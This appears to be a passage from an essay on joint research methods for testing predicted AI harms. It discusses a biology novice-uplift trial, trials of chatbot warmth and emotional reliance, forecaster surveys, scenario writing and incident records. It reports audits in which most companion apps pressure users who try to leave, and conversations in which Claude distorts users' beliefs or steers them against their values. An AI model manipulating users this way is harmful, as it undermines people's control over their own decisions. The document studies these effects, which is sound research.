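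The trial doesn't settle how much risk newer models pose. The newest models it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in its last weeks, and companies have released several generations since. Novices may also have become better at using models. During the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

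A trial's main weakness is that its result goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session, which is fast for a study of this size, but the companies had already replaced the models. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the laboratory, tasks and scoring ready and repeating the trial with each major generation of models.

### What an evaluation can establish

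A second biology study seems to contradict the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks to do on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

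The two results are compatible because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. A similar gap could appear in research on chatbots:

| What researchers observe | Biology | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| A model alone | It answers expert questions | It behaves like a friend |
| A person using it for a limited task | Novices answer more questions correctly | Users report feeling attached |
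| A person acting in realistic conditions | Novices try to do the laboratory work | Users follow or reject poor advice |
| The harm itself | A human-caused outbreak | Lasting loss of control over decisions |

People often mistake evidence from one row for evidence about the next. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for AI ethics and AI safety to work together is a joint account of what evaluations can and cannot establish. They looked for common themes in the 163 papers that seriously engage with the other field or combine both fields' concerns. About three quarters of these papers, in both ethics and safety, question or discuss what evidence a safety claim needs.

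Researchers in both fields have warned that a measurement can be accurate and the conclusion drawn from it still wrong. In one paper, ethics researchers object that evaluations can measure what a model does but not how it affects the way people think and behave. In another, safety researchers warn that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may be detecting something simpler, such as the word "not".

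A joint account could begin as a short statement that evaluators publish with every evaluation. They would say whether they observed a model or people, which versions they tested, what claim the result supports, what result would have counted against it, and what further evidence a reader would need to move down a row in the table. Ethics researchers know more about measuring effects on people, and safety researchers have thought more about how a result might change with a more capable model, so each could correct the other's drafts. If they couldn't agree on what a result established, they could publish both readings with a study that would decide between them.

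Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest four other subjects for joint work:

- Conflicts between safeguards: methods that reduce toxic language have also made models more biased against marginalised groups, so researchers could study which protections interfere with each other and who is harmed.
- Openly published models: publishing a model makes it easier to misuse, but restricting access gives more power to a few companies. Few technical proposals address both problems.
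- Groups of AI systems: systems that are safe individually may fail together, for example because they share a faulty component. Only six of the 163 papers discuss this.
- Public oversight of the AI race: most papers on the subject agree that competition discourages precautions. But among papers that bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss what public oversight needs, compared with one of the 21 from ethics.

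These are suggestions more than a ranking. A language model assigned the themes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check them against an independent judgement. The papers also come from the small minority that already address the other field.

### What the chatbot trials have found

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the largest trial of emotional reliance in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional subjects, and others British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

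People who used the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, and their reliance was 2.7 points higher. Discussing emotional subjects rather than politics raised reliance more, by 8.6 points, and the gap grew over the month. But "reliance" here combines wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using its information, and a person can do all of these and still make good decisions.

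Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern found in addiction. Random variation in people's answers would put some of them in this group, so the figure is not an estimate of how many became dependent. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects, it was one in 11.

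Kirk and colleagues found that using a warm chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on mental health or loneliness. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. This was probably because discussing politics helped, judging by the people who had only one conversation. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

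*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial of Replika, a popular companion chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, which is a good reason not to call every repeated use of a chatbot an addiction.

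*Tailored to you* (2026) reviews research on advice. In one study, people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In another, flattering advice made people less willing to behave considerately towards others. The second result is closer to the feared harm because it concerns what people intend to do, but it still doesn't show that they lost control of the choice.

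None of these studies tests the forecast for 2029. A suitable trial would need about 4,000 people in two equal groups. If roughly 20% of each group followed poor advice, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish no effect from a five-point one. With groups as small as those in the biology trial, the margin would be about 13 points. The researchers should agree in advance that the result counts against the forecast if the whole 95% interval lies below five points.

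Researchers should also recruit people who already use a warm chatbot daily and switch half of them to a formal one. This avoids giving lonely people a product that the researchers suspect is harmful, which would be hard to justify. Many of those switched might stay for the full year, because Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like the colder versions more over time. But if reliance does lasting damage, a year with a formal chatbot may not undo it, and the trial would miss the harm.

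### Naming early signs in advance

Before collecting data, a researcher looking for early signs of a harm states which observation would raise her estimate of its likelihood, by how much, and which observation would lower it. She then takes measurements on a fixed schedule. If she chose the sign after seeing the data, she could almost always find one that supported her view.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the biology trial were known. The respondents predicted the results and estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

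| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this could have been caused by either the trial's result or one another's forecasts, which they had also seen.

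Respondents also estimated the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group finished, compared with 5% of the others. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%. By that estimate, a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill.

Both sides could use this sign, but the repeat trial would need to be much larger to detect the change forecasters expect. In the second survey, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish in 2026. Telling 7% from 5% reliably would take about 2,200 people in each group. A trial of the original size could detect the jump to 25%, so it would be better for warning of a large change than for measuring a gradual one.

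The main weakness of early signs is that their link to the harm is itself a forecast. Nobody has observed enough human-caused outbreaks to check whether a fivefold improvement in novices' success would double the risk. A sign can also change for reasons unrelated to the harm.

Research on chatbots has both problems. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* asked for "a collection of indicators that correspond with human disempowerment" instead of a single score. Sharma and colleagues measured several by using an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, distorted belief, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

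Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. However, this trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, and the kind of user who does so may have changed. Users also rated the worrying conversations more highly than average, so a company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

Researchers could agree now on a small set of signs for 2028:

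| Sign | Latest measurement | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How friend-like new models are, on a ten-point scale | Rising by 0.95 points a year, 2023–2025 | Continues to rise | Levels off or falls |
| Companion apps that pressure users who say goodbye | Five of six audited | Still most apps | One or none of the six |
| Severe distortion in a random sample of conversations | Below one in 1,000 | Doubles, using the same tool | Stays flat while use grows |

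(The thresholds are illustrative. The model trend comes from Kirk and colleagues, and the audit is summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.)

The last sign deserves the most weight because it is closest to the harm. If models became friendlier for two years and severe distortion did not increase, foresight researchers should become less confident that friendliness leads to loss of control.

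### Writing scenarios with affected people

Technical experts can say what a future system might do, but they often know little about the lives of the people it would affect. Joint scenario writing draws on both groups. Before the experts speak, organisers ask people in different situations to describe how a harm could unfold for them and what might prevent it, so that nobody just repeats the experts' story. The experts then check which stories are technically possible, and the group combines those into a few scenarios. For each scenario, the group names an observable sign that events are heading that way.

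In a well-known case from politics, 22 South Africans met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch in 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, to write scenarios for the country's next decade. They included politicians, trade unionists, economists and business executives. One of their four scenarios, Icarus, described a popular new government whose spending caused an economic crisis. Because people from the left had helped write it, their allies could not easily dismiss the warning as business propaganda.

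For chatbots, the group might include teenagers, isolated older people, counsellors and the engineers who build companion apps. An engineer might imagine a system that grows more persuasive over time. A widow might worry more about an update that changed her companion's personality overnight, and say she would pay almost anything to get the old one back. Someone else might explain that a chatbot gave her the confidence to leave a violent partner. Researchers who heard her would know to measure gains in control as well as losses. A study designed only by worried people could leave out the gains.

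Scenarios' main weakness is that they can be vivid and widely accepted without being likely. South Africa's new government did not spend its way into a crisis, but nobody can show how much the Mont Fleur scenarios contributed to that. The choice of participants also matters. Most Mont Fleur participants were prominent people rather than the poor South Africans who would have suffered most in a crisis. Recruiting less prominent people takes time. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that field studies depend on good partnerships and might take ten times as long for a smaller result.

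Scenarios are therefore most useful for choosing what to measure. The widow's story, for example, suggests asking users in the 2029 trial how much they would pay, or what they would agree to, to keep a particular version.

### Recording incidents so that they settle forecasts

Most incident records describe what happened in whatever detail a reporter or company chose to give. A record can settle a forecast only if it covers the exact conditions the forecaster specified. Researchers can collect this information by adding an item to the reporting form for each condition in existing forecasts. They also need to record both failed and successful attempts, and have someone with no stake in the forecast decide whether the conditions were met.

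Without this preparation, the Hugging Face attack left one crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration unsettled, because it is unclear whether OpenAI's pauses count as disabling an AI system. If the question had specified whether a two-week pause counted, and OpenAI had reported exactly what it stopped and for how long, the forecast would now have a clear answer.

The outbreak forecast for 2028 could also be hard to score. It covers only human-caused outbreaks, and people may disagree about the cause, as they still do with Covid-19. Forecasters should decide in advance how to score an outbreak whose cause stays in dispute. The forecasts of the biology trial were easy to score because they were about the trial's own main outcome.

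Sharma and colleagues found chatbot users who sent messages the AI had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A useful record of such a case would include what the user wanted before the conversation, how long she had used the chatbot, what it recommended, what she did, and what she thought of the decision three months later. Records like this could settle a second forecast, for example that by the end of 2028 investigators will verify at least 100 cases in which an adult made a major financial or family decision on a chatbot's advice and against her own earlier wishes.

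The main weakness is that people must design the form before they know what will go wrong. An unforeseen harm may fit none of the questions, so the form also needs space for a plain description. Strict verification also excludes real cases, and without a count of users, even 100 verified cases would not show how common the problem is.

### How each researcher should update

Two hypothetical researchers illustrate how these findings should affect opinion. One studies future risks and expects reliance on chatbots to weaken many people's control. The other studies present harms and has interviewed people harmed by chatbots, but thinks serious harm is confined to a vulnerable few. Each splits the forecast into two steps: warm chatbots make people more reliant, and this reliance produces the five-point effect within a year.

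| | Foresight researcher | Present-day researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trials | 70% × 50% = 35% | 40% × 20% = 8% |
| After the 2025 and 2026 studies | 90% × 50% = 45% | 80% × 20% = 16% |
| If the 2029 trial finds the effect | 89% | 66% |
| If the 2029 trial rules it out | 8% | 2% |

The studies so far should make both researchers more confident of the first step, because Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the chatbot's warmth and found that reliance rose. Nobody has tested the second step, so the studies should barely change either researcher's view of it. The foresight researcher therefore shouldn't cite the existing trials as proof that people are losing control. The present-day researcher should accept that some reliance develops in ordinary adults, not only in vulnerable ones, though the average effect is small.

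The last two rows assume that each result of the 2029 trial would be ten times as likely if it were correct as if it were wrong. This allows for the possibility that following poor advice in a test is a bad measure of control in life. The present-day researcher should think the effect more likely than not after a positive result, and the foresight researcher should abandon this forecast after a negative one. She could still argue that the harm takes ten years, but only as a new forecast with its own early signs.

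A negative result would not show that chatbots are safe. If 2% of users lost control completely and nobody else was affected, the average difference could be at most two points, well below the threshold. The result would not address the concern of a researcher studying present harms that a vulnerable few are affected, and she would need interviews and incident records to pursue it.

### When separate work is better

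Some researchers worry that joint work would let the better-funded side set the terms. Bo and colleagues quote an interviewee who said of a conference meant to unite the fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee said the conference's attempts to bridge the fields had not worked that year. Bo and colleagues add that grants described in terms of technical alignment can discourage researchers from writing proposals to study people.

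Money and access have also shaped the studies of predicted harms. Two funders of the biology trial, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. *Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom work for Anthropic, whose chatbot the paper studies. The findings were not flattering, but outsiders could not easily repeat the work without the same access.

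Disclosure helps, but it does not give the weaker side any power. For the 2029 trial, each side could have a veto over the choice of main outcome, its own budget for analysis, and the right to publish without a company's approval. If the richer side refused those terms, the other would be better off working alone.

Another worry is what Bo and colleagues call *human-washing*, which means including human participants for show without doing the study well. A simple test is whether anything the participants said or did could have changed the conclusion. If a safety team finishes its measure of control, then interviews ten chatbot users and quotes two of them in the introduction, the interviews fail the test. They would pass if the team had done them first and dropped a question the users found meaningless. A team without the time or skill to do this should publish its technical result and state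 plainly that it did not study people.

Joint work can also reduce researchers' independence. If two studies each have a 20% chance of missing a real harm and their faults are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the fault is in a questionnaire they share, both could miss it 20% of the time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that communities may do better by working in parallel, and that bridging them could weaken governance in some cases.

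Separate work is better when one team is checking another's result, when nobody yet knows which measure to use, or when critics want to challenge an assumption that the other side's funding depends on. It is also better when researchers in the other field have nothing to add, as in most technical work on making models robust. Joint work is worth the extra effort when both sides need to accept the result, or when neither side has both the access and the skills to produce it.

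Researchers can also combine a trial with fieldwork. For the chatbot forecast, both sides could first agree on the forecast's wording, the main outcome and the result that would count against the forecast. One team could then run the trial while another spent the year with users, and neither would see the other's findings until both had written up their own.
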